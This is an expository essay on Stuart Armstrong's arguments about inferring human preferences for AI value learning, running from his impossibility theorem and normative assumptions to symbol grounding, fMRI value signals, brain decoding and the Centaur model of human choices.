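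Theorem 1 concerns black-box access. Armstrong's argument needs structured white-box access, at least to the parts of the brain that contain mental models. To infer Ruth's preference, an observer must know not only that one pattern of activity in her brain beats another, but also that the patterns represent tea and coffee and that winning means "better".

Many algorithms produce the same policy, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm, so complete knowledge at one level does not determine the next. Armstrong thinks a simplicity prior works well for inferring an algorithm from behaviour but badly for inferring labels from an algorithm. If we require only that observations feed into beliefs and preferences, and that both feed into whatever selects actions, we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. We can also reduce both parts to channels that only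 pass information along, and call everything else the action selector. This is the indifferent pair again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between the parts.

A commenter objected that dividing a program into parts usually makes it shorter. For example, when hockey teams switch sides for the second period, a description that keeps each team's aim separate from its skills only has to change the aim. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is probably not the one that separates preferences from everything else, but he conceded that it might be and that researchers should investigate.

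The commenter has a good point. If Ruth's brain uses the same planning machinery for tea, tickets and holidays, a short description of her brain may well separate the machinery from the goals. But the description wouldn't label them. If one part contains "the left-hand goal", that could be where the team wants the puck to go or where it wants to keep the puck away from.

### The same proof for a whole brain

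In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a commenter asked how partial preferences, which Armstrong then called *proto-preferences*, could be identifiable when he had proved that preferences are not. The commenter said that the impossibility results applied "word-for-word". Armstrong replied that his definition uses the internals of the algorithm, which can differ between two agents with the same policy. He said it also adds the normative assumption that the comparisons found there correspond to what the person wants.

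The commenter was right about the proof. Let $b$ be a complete record of Ruth's brain and behaviour in every situation, and let $q$ be a function that turns a reward function into such a record. If $q$ outputs $b$ for every input, then $q(R) = b$ for every reward function $R$. This is the proof of Theorem 1 with a brain in place of a policy. Even an observer who knew the state of every neuron could therefore attribute any preferences at all to Ruth.

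To get a definite answer, the observer needs a rule $f$ for reading preferences from the record:

$$R = f(b).$$

Once the rule is fixed, so are her preferences. Armstrong's normative assumption supplies part of such a rule.

Theorem 1 is about policies, so it does not strictly apply to Armstrong's proposal, which uses internal models. But the proposal still needs normative assumptions, and Armstrong has never claimed otherwise.

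An observer who knows only Ruth's behaviour can also choose a rule, such as revealed preference theory's, which counts whatever she chooses as what she wants. But a rule that uses the brain can distinguish two Alices who always act alike, which no rule that uses only the policy can do. It may also be more believable. Ruth might accept that she wants what she finds better when she imagines it, but not that she wants every ticket she buys.

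### Reversing the labels

Reversing a person's planner and rewards together leaves her policy unchanged (Proposition 8). The same reversal is possible inside her head, where it doesn't even require a different program. Suppose one circuit in Ruth's brain produces 0.8 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, and another picks the drink with the higher number. She picks tea, which is the drink she wants more if the numbers measure desire, and the drink she dreads more if they measure dread. The circuits are identical in both interpretations, and the observer has only replaced the rule $f$ with $-f$.

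Armstrong responds by making the concept of a preference so rich that only something that is clearly a preference fits it. For example, an observer could assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes tend to come with personal crises, and that a red face and shouting mean anger. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he also mentions regret, which shows that an outcome differed from what the person's model led her to expect. If Ruth dreaded tea, she should be relieved when the café runs out of it.

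This makes the reversal harder but not impossible, because the observer can reverse the other labels too. The observer can call her disappointment relief and her smile a grimace, and take "good" in her speech to mean "bad". This interpretation is absurd, but it is consistent with everything in her brain.

Still, it takes very little to exclude it. Suppose an observer has found 100 comparisons in Ruth's brain but does not know which side of each is better. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label them. If all the comparisons feed into one circuit that weighs them against each other, the observer can see which of them pull in the same direction. That leaves only two labellings, one the reverse of the other. A single assumption, such as that Ruth would rather not burn her hand, then settles all 100. If the comparisons fell into three unconnected groups, the observer would need three assumptions. These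 are still normative assumptions, but hardly anyone would dispute them.

Deciding which comparisons belong to her takes much more. The commenter pointed out that an observer still needs to know which models are "my models" and which labels are "my valence tags", meaning the person's own marks of good and bad. When Ruth chooses a present for her sister, she imagines what her sister would like, so her brain contains a model in which coffee is better than tea. That model is Ruth's guess at her sister's preference. Similarly, a reader of a crime novel may imagine the murderer's relief when the police leave. Armstrong's list of the fragments an observer can expect to find includes judgements of one person's actions from another person's point of view.

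Armstrong doesn't count reflexes as preferences, but he does count people's attitudes towards their own reflexes. The assumption that preferences change slowly fits a religious belief, which can last a lifetime, but not hunger, which can disappear within an hour. No single assumption settles all of these cases, so choosing $f$ mostly involves drawing boundaries rather than fixing the sign.

### Borrowing the labels from other people

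Armstrong hopes to take the missing assumptions from people's ability to understand each other. In *Is my result wrong?*, he supposes that every person $H$ has an empathy module $E_H$, which estimates what someone wants from a history of that person's behaviour. Evolution has left these modules much the same in everyone. If $h_K$ is a history of Kate's behaviour in typical circumstances, and $\check{h}_K$ is the history of her own deliberations, which only she can observe, then

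$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K).$$

Two observers, H and J, will roughly agree with each other and with Kate about what she wants. Her own estimate also draws on her mental models, which connects the idea to partial preferences.

This would provide a rule that people already use, so nobody would have to invent one. For this reason, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He adds that learning one person's values does not reveal anyone else's, whereas the assumptions people use to interpret each other would work for anyone.

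The commenter objected that an empathy module is as hard to identify as a preference, because an observer has to decide which part of the brain it is and what its output means. Armstrong agreed that extracting the module is no easier, but he didn't think either task was insoluble.

The formula also covers only typical circumstances. Ruth's friends probably agree about her tea, but they may disagree about whether her evening notes or her morning purchases show what she wants. Their empathy modules would then supply more than one rule.

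### A mind without a preference part

Another commenter, replying to Armstrong's account of the three levels, asked what happens if no part of the mind corresponds to preferences. A brain might have parameters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with preferences given by some function $f(a,b,c,d)$ that only outside observers would calculate, never the brain. Inflation is similar, because economists calculate it from the prices in many shops and it can't be found in any one of them.

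Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but he thought they might turn out to be a natural way once someone had defined them well. Although he locates preferences inside the brain, his definition doesn't require a preference module, only that people represent two situations and mark one as better. Different parts of the brain could do this on different occasions, and none would have to store a list of what Ruth wants.

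The commenter also noticed that a program could calculate something called "preferences" and delete it at once, without changing what the program does. An observer could exclude such calculations by counting only comparisons that influence behaviour, but this rule could also exclude a wish of the kind Armstrong wants to find, one that goes unfulfilled. Ruth's comparison between next month with a pass and next month without one does not influence her morning purchase, and if it led to no notes either, it would affect her behaviour almost as little as the deleted calculation affects the program's.

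A creature that makes no comparisons has no preferences by Armstrong's definition. He illustrates this in his research agenda with a story about evolution that he says is not meant to be accurate. Newly hatched turtles walk towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land, and artificial lamps now lead them astray. An observer of their behaviour could say that they want light, or that they want the sea and make mistakes. In Armstrong's story they want neither, because they follow an instinct and have no model of where they are going. He thinks preferences appeared only with animals that could plan, since planners need some way to rank their plans.

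### Preferences in the model of a person

Charlie Steiner, who commented on the agenda, took the objection further. He argued that people are clusters of atoms, and atoms have no preferences. Preferences appear only when someone uses a simplified description of the atoms as a person who believes and wants things, so they belong to that description, not to the person. Once a designer has chosen a method and a model of humans, there are no further "actual preferences" for a machine to check its results against. Steiner found this liberating, because a machine could then aim to model people the way they want to be modelled, but he admitted that this would be hard to explain to the public.

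He also thinks preferences appear only at a certain level of detail. If Ruth wants to be healthy, she isn't thinking about her cells or the state of each organ. With present medicine, wanting health and wanting healthy organs lead to the same treatments. With better technology, someone who wants health might be happy to replace her organs with machines, while someone who wants to keep her body as it is would refuse. A machine that learns only to predict Ruth may come to describe her in terms of cells, where this distinction is hard to find.

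Armstrong suggested saying instead that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that a machine should therefore look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. This does not quite answer Steiner's claim that the atoms contain no preferences, since contradictory preferences are still preferences.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, however, Armstrong comes close to agreeing with him, writing that nobody can simply learn human values because they don't exist in the world, whereas the way people model each other's values does exist.

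A reader of another of Armstrong's posts, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argued the opposite. He said that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. In his view, the numbers in a reward function may be a matter of interpretation, but the preference is not. He compared this to temperature. The same water can be described as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but boiling water is hotter on either scale.

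The comparison with temperature also helps answer Steiner's argument. Temperature is a simplified description of many molecules, and no single molecule has one, but a thermometer can still be wrong. Similarly, preferences could depend on a simplified description and an observer could still be wrong about them. Temperature is objective because every good method ranks the same cup first. Good methods probably agree about happiness and agony too, but equally careful methods give opposite answers about Ruth's tickets.

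### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a desire because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Armstrong says his proposal conflicts with some versions of this view. If a computer stored Ruth's entire policy in a huge table, it could look up each situation and do what she would do, without imagining or comparing anything. If only inputs and outputs matter, the computer wants everything Ruth wants. By Armstrong's definition, however, it has no partial preferences.

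Many functionalists, however, include a state's relations to other mental states in its role. They can agree with Armstrong about the table and also have a reason to reject the reversed labels, because they define a desire partly by its leading people to pursue its object. A number that makes Ruth pick tea is then a desire for tea by definition. This is still an assumption about what counts as a preference, but it follows from a general theory of the mind and was not invented to fix her case.

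In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong lists three ways to learn about someone's internal models. An observer can look at the models directly, watch for regret and surprise, or trust what people say under certain conditions. The observer can assign different preferences to two agents who always behave alike only by looking at their models directly. The other two methods depend on the observer's judgement about which behaviour shows regret or honesty. Armstrong expects, for example, that a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer will be more truthful than an employee with an insecure job speaking on a stage in front of the whole office.

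Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals avoid this problem in theory, because they are about what Ruth would think, not what she would answer. But in practice an observer without access to her brain has to rely on her answers, which are part of her policy. So the theorem, even read literally, still applies to the practical version of the method. Armstrong says the definition is still useful because it shows when a method stops being reliable. If answers count only as evidence of what happens in her models, an observer has a reason to ignore them when she is likely to lie.

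### Mental states or patterns of choice

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether preferences are mental states. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. The flatmate's simple explanation is that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

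A formal theory of choice can't represent her preference as "coffee over tea", because she sometimes chooses tea. It has to describe the options in more detail, such as coffee on a morning with no meeting, enough time and enough coffee left for the flatmate. Thoma calls attitudes to such detailed options "fine-grained" and attitudes such as liking the taste of coffee "coarse-grained". Coarse-grained attitudes are real mental states that explain what people do. But a sleepy person who makes coffee usually thinks only of coffee and never forms an attitude to the full description. Thoma concludes that the preferences in formal theories are best understood as patterns of choice.

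Partial preferences are much like Thoma's coarse-grained attitudes, so Armstrong can accept most of what she says and still maintain that partial preferences exist in the mind. The utility function he builds from them is the most fine-grained attitude possible, since it ranks complete worlds with their histories. If Thoma is right, nothing in Ruth's mind corresponds to that function, so an observer who constructs it has not discovered a mental state.

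Thoma describes a theory of choice called *decision field theory*, in which a person evaluates one aspect of an option at a time, her attention moves between aspects at random, and she decides when the combined evaluation reaches a threshold. This fits the idea of many small models well. But if an aspect counts for more when she attends to it for longer, its weight in a particular choice depends partly on chance.

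Thoma and Armstrong disagree about how much behaviour can reveal. Thoma argues that choices are just as good a guide to coarse-grained attitudes as fine-grained mental preferences would be, because the two diverge only when people act against their preferences, and in those cases the preference wouldn't explain the choice anyway. This is a good reply if the aim is to explain why Ruth bought the day ticket, but for a machine that is supposed to help her, the cases in which she acts against her preferences matter most.

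### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect record of Ruth's partial preferences would not show that a machine should satisfy them. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, notes in a brief that developers train models on human preferences and on synthetic ones generated by language models. A synthetic preference does not come from any person's mental model, so Armstrong's definition would exclude it unless it happened to match a preference somebody has.

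In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target, arguing that people construct them from reasons and values. Ruth may prefer the monthly pass because she dislikes waste or because she is saving for a trip to Rome. Her preference is the same in both cases, but if the trip is cancelled, only her dislike of waste would remain a reason to buy it. A machine that recorded only the preference could not determine whether to keep buying the pass. Armstrong's agenda partly deals with this by treating her wish to take the trip as a separate preference, if an observer can find it.

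Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the standard theory of rational choice does not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable preferences. They propose that machines should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate these standards. This would deal better with the cruel man whose beliefs are all accurate, because a good assistant could refuse to help him.

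Changing the target does not remove the need for normative assumptions. People have to agree on the standards, and a machine has to interpret them. Suppose the standard for a ticket machine is that it must not exploit its customers' short-sightedness. To apply this standard to Ruth, the machine needs some assumption about whether she is making a mistake by buying day tickets. But it needs much less than a utility function over whole worlds. It could show her how much the pass would save and let her decide.

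## Finding mental models in the brain

To read a partial preference such as "I wish I was rich" from Ruth's brain, an observer would have to find the activity that represents her being rich, the activity that represents her being poor, and whatever marks being rich as better. Armstrong has proposed a test for what a piece of brain activity represents. Neuroscientists have found signals that rise with how much people value things, but they mostly identify these signals by comparing them with people's choices.

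### A test for what a symbol means

Philosophers have long asked how a symbol in a mind can be about something in the world, and they call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong's post *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* turns it into a question that measurements can answer. An internal variable $X$ is a symbol for a feature $x$ of the world, within a set of environments $E$, if knowing $X$ lets you predict $x$ well in $E$. One measure of this is mutual information,

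$$I(X;x) = H(x) - H(x \mid X),$$

where $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ in bits, and $H(x \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know $X$.

Suppose half the customers at the café are rich, and a pattern in Ruth's brain correctly indicates whether a customer is rich 90% of the time. Without the pattern, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each customer is rich, and the pattern removes about 0.53 bits of it. At a fancy-dress party where half the guests are rich, the same pattern might be right only 55% of the time and remove about 0.007 bits. The pattern is therefore a fairly good symbol for wealth in the café but nearly useless as one at the party.

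Armstrong specifies the environments because people usually show that someone doesn't understand a thing by finding a case they get wrong. *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat* compares several ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse. A door alarm goes off when opening the door breaks a circuit. A burglar can avoid it by climbing through a window, and the wind can set it off, so its state is better evidence about the circuit than about burglars. A heat-detecting camera works in more situations, but a bear could trigger it. A human guard is harder to fool than either, though an intruder disguised as a table might get past the guard and not the camera. No detector is right in every environment, so on this account no symbol has a perfect meaning.

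Features that normally occur together make the test easier to pass. If a neural network learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs, its output is an equally good symbol for "cat" and for "black" until someone shows it a white cat. Armstrong says each of these concepts is in the other's *web of connotations*. "Rich" and "lives in a large house" also usually go together in Ruth's experience. Since partial models mostly concern ordinary situations, he thinks an observer can often treat such concepts as the same.

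The distinction matters once a machine can create unusual situations, such as a large house with a ruinous mortgage. Armstrong's research agenda suggests using the connotations in these cases. If someone prefers "natural" products, the word may lose its meaning in a world with very different technology, but its connotations of "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting" still apply. The observer would then have to decide how much of the preference to assign to each connotation.

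The test also cannot reliably separate what a symbol means from what a person believes. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines someone who has only seen white rabbits. Her word for them may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while she believes that all rabbits are white. She will act and think much the same in either case, at least in circumstances she has already met.

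Whether an association is a belief or part of a person's mental picture can matter for preferences. Suppose every rich person Ruth has known was lonely, and she doesn't want to be rich. If she believes that wealth makes people lonely, a machine following Armstrong's rule about mistaken beliefs would correct for this and perhaps make her rich. If loneliness is part of what she pictures as being rich, there is no belief to correct. To tell which is the case, an observer would need to see how she reacts to a rich person with many friends.

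### Variables that fit too well

A reader of *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objected that starting with variables assumes the hardest part is already done, since a child can use a cup long before having a word for it. Armstrong can reply that an observer only needs to know what a variable tracks, not how it came to have meaning. But a brain isn't already divided into labelled variables, and an observer who can choose them freely can find one that correlates with almost anything.

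A standard brain map contains 338,634 two-millimetre cubes that may hold grey matter (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013, *The valuation system*). Suppose the activity in every cube is pure noise, equally likely to be high or low whenever Ruth sees a face. The observer shows her 20 faces and tries rules of the form "exactly one of these two cubes is active". Each rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the wealth of all 20 people. But there are 57 billion pairs, so about 55,000 rules will match perfectly.

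Another 20 faces would probably eliminate all of these rules, but the observer could then find new matches among rules with three or four cubes. Armstrong calls this problem overfitting. An observer can also overfit the description of the world, for example by listing every state of a nearby waterfall that occurs while a pattern in Ruth's brain is active, and declaring that the pattern means "the waterfall is in one of these states". This definition fits because the observer compiled the list to match the pattern.

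Armstrong's remedy is to penalise complicated definitions. This requires a simplicity prior, and in the greenhouse example he assumes a "sensible" computer language for it. The choice of language therefore matters, as it did for compatible pairs, but here new observations can correct a poor choice, because rules that match by chance make different predictions about the next face.

He illustrates what the prior is supposed to detect with a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English could make it possible to translate the whole book. If the book were random marks instead, a "translation" that turned them into an encyclopaedia would have to contain all the information itself. By the same reasoning, a short rule that reads facts about the world from many different states of Ruth's brain is evidence that her brain represents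 those facts, but a rule as long as the facts it yields is not.

Simplicity helps less in ruling out a variable that predicts well but isn't Ruth's. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent machine with access to everything a person's senses take in. It could estimate the temperature far better than the person could from feeling hot or cold. Such a machine could also infer that a customer is rich from a watch at the edge of Ruth's vision that she never noticed. Its estimate of wealth is a function of what is in her head, and it passes the test in more environments than her own idea of wealth does, so testing more faces won't rule it out. The instruction "make the best estimate from all her sensory data" may even be shorter than a description of her own rough idea.

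Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that a concept exists in someone's mind. In another of Armstrong's examples, a person feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. An observer can combine the two feelings into a feature called "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly, even if her own models have no such feature.

Armstrong therefore advises starting with a concept people use and looking for how the brain implements it, rather than choosing the internal variable with the highest correlation. For instance, one could find which parts of the brain respond to the question "are you feeling hot?" and which produce the answer "yes". This is sensible, but it uses the observer's knowledge of what feeling hot is like and of when people answer such questions truthfully.

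### Signals that rise with value

An observer can test whether a symbol in Ruth's brain stands for wealth by comparing it with her bank records. The observer has no similar record for "better", because what is better for Ruth is what the observer is trying to find out. Neuroscientists have used choices and ratings instead of such a record.

Bartra and colleagues combined 206 experiments with 3,857 participants in total and a median of 17 per experiment. All the experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Participants received or considered money, drinks, pictures, social feedback and other things they liked or disliked. The researchers collected the locations where activity rose or fell with value, and compared their clustering with that of thousands of random arrangements.

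For each region, the table gives the percentage of studies that reported an effect within ten millimetres of the point where such effects were most common. Of the 206 studies, 200 reported activity that rose with value and 77 reported activity that fell as value rose.

| Region | Rises with value | Falls with value |
|---|---|---|
| Left striatum | 42.0% | 14.3% |
| Right striatum | 40.5% | 15.6% |
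| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 23.5% | no significant cluster |
| Left anterior insula | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| Right anterior insula | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Activity in the anterior insula rises with value in some studies and falls in others. Bartra and colleagues suggest that it responds to anything important, whether a large gain or a large loss. Activity mostly rises with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the front of the brain) and the lower front part of the striatum (deep inside the brain). This holds for money and for basic rewards such as food, both when people decide and when they receive the outcome. The researchers call these two regions a "valuation system".

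This is good evidence for a general value signal. The percentages measure how well studies agree about its location, not its strength or how reliably it could be read in one person. The signal also isn't a partial preference. If it rises when Ruth thinks about tea, we can't tell from this whether she is comparing tea with coffee or with nothing, or what she is holding fixed.

Brain imaging might still help with the weights of partial preferences, which need a common scale. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment by Chib and others in which activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with what people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks alike. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (2015) reports a similar correlation across four kinds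 of goods, which held when the researchers left out any one kind. This doesn't show that each kind would produce the correlation on its own. Experiments with snacks and trinkets also don't test whether people value loyalty to a sister on the same scale as a trip to Rome.

*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) covers only experiments that measured value with one kind of auction. A participant makes a bid, and buys the item at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than her bid. As in Armstrong's chocolate auction, her best bid is what the item is worth to her. The conference abstract covers 24 studies with 731 participants. Activity rose with the bids in regions including the striatum on both sides and two parts of the right prefrontal cortex. Here too, the researchers found a value signal by looking for activity that matched behaviour.

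These signals are also hard to interpret when people are imagining a situation. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 experiments and found that the value regions overlap considerably with the default mode network. This network is more active when people aren't busy with an outside task, including when they daydream or remember. If activity in the overlapping part rises while Ruth imagines next month with a monthly pass, she may find the prospect attractive, or she may just be imagining it vividly.

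### Predicting choices from responses without a choice

One experiment comes close to a one-step hypothetical, in which a person only has to think about something, not answer. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded how people's brains responded to options when those people were not making a decision. They fitted a statistical model relating these responses to choices, and used it to predict choices involving new items and new groups of people. They concluded that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible. It could be useful where people have no opportunity to choose or their choices are a poor source of data.

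The measured response is attractive for Armstrong's purposes because it isn't itself an answer that Ruth could change to please someone. But Smith and colleagues trained their model to predict what people choose. If people consistently buy day tickets they don't want, the most accurate model will learn to predict that they buy day tickets.

Such a predictor does not have to use a value signal. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted which of two food packages people would choose with up to 61.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictive activity came from a frontal region and a visual region. Activity in a visual region may show which package drew someone's attention without showing which one they wanted.

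An accuracy of 61.2% is also far below what an observer of one person would need. If repeated readings had independent errors, a majority vote would need about 50 of them to reach 95%. Armstrong expects one or two questions to change how someone feels about a small violin, so the preference would probably have changed by the end of 50 repetitions. Better scanners and methods may reduce that number, but the accuracy of a single reading matters more here than in a study that can average over many people.

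### Reading an imagined scene

Other researchers have made more progress with the content of mental models. For *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa recorded the brain activity of six people while they watched short videos, and trained a program to turn that activity into written descriptions. The descriptions were good enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time. The method still worked when participants only remembered the videos, with accuracy reaching about 40% for the best of them.

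Armstrong's approach requires that patterns grounded in what Ruth sees keep their meaning when she imagines something. Horikawa's result supports this for remembered scenes, because he trained the program on brain activity from people watching scenes, not remembering them. It is less clear that the program would work for a scene that never happened, such as Ruth's life with a million euros. A description of that scene also would not include whether she liked it, so the method finds part of a mental model but not a comparison.

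To find a partial preference, an experimenter might combine this kind of decoding with a value signal. Ruth would imagine next month with the pass and then without it. The experimenter would use her brain activity to check that only the pass had changed, then compare the value signals for the two scenes. Vague scenes would be a problem, since a program that produces fluent descriptions may add details Ruth never imagined. The experimenter would also have to separate the value signal from the activity of imagining, perhaps by having her picture many scenes with equal effort.

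### Centaur

A different line of work predicts behaviour without measuring brains. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. The typical probability it gave to what a person did was about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44 and 0.56). Centaur also predicted behaviour well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

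After the extra training, Centaur's internal activity also predicted people's brain activity in fMRI experiments better. Binz and colleagues see this as a sign that the model captures something of how people think. But two sets of variables can match statistically without sharing a mechanism, as the example of fear and disgust shows.

Critics have found that Centaur behaves in ways no person would. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick a particular option. Centaur often kept giving answers that fitted the original task, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data without relying on the instructions as a person would.

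Even without these failures, Centaur would be a model of the policy. It predicts what people do, including their mistakes, without identifying which actions are mistakes. Someone could inspect its variables, but these need not match the ones in Ruth's head. Theorem 1 therefore applies to its predictions, however accurate they become.

A model like this could still help Armstrong by estimating Ruth's answers to the many one-step hypotheticals that nobody can ask her about. But an observer would need a reason to believe that those answers reflect comparisons in her mental models.

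### Checking brain signals against choices

Bartra and colleagues counted one outcome as more valuable than another if participants preferred it, meaning that they would choose it. In some cases, such as larger versus smaller sums of money, the researchers assumed the preference. They excluded studies that inferred value from the brain activity itself, since those could not provide independent evidence that the activity represents value. This is good practice for finding which brain regions accompany choice, but if choices define value, the resulting signal cannot show that a choice was a mistake.

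Suppose researchers record two signals in Ruth's brain on 100 mornings at the ticket machine. Signal A is higher for the day ticket on 95 mornings, and signal B is higher for the monthly pass on 90. She buys the day ticket every time. If the researchers judge the signals by her choices, they will conclude that A is a good measure of value, and they might discard B or reverse its sign and report that it falls with value. But B may reflect the comparison she makes when she imagines next month, and on Armstrong's account that comparison is her partial preference for the pass.

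Researchers can reduce this dependence by calibrating the signal on easy choices, where hardly anyone doubts that people choose what they want. For example, Ruth prefers €20 to €5, and tea to seawater. If the signal matches her preferences in hundreds of such cases, researchers can apply it to the tickets without using her ticket purchases. This assumes only that Ruth's easy choices are rational.

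It does require the signal to mean the same thing at the ticket machine as it did for money and seawater. If the calibrated signal favours the pass but Ruth buys a day ticket, one researcher may conclude that she made a mistake, and another that the signal doesn't work for purchases with delayed benefits. The second conclusion is plausible, because most of the experiments involve small rewards that people receive soon. More easy cases wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both researchers already agree about those.

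Measuring people's brain activity when they receive an outcome is a way to check whether their choice was a mistake without using the choice itself as the standard. If a doughnut produces a strong value signal when Alice orders it and a weak one when she eats it, she may have misjudged how much she would enjoy it. But this counts as a mistake only if the signal while eating matters more than the signal while ordering. Someone who orders a salad for her health may show a weak signal while eating it without having made a mistake.
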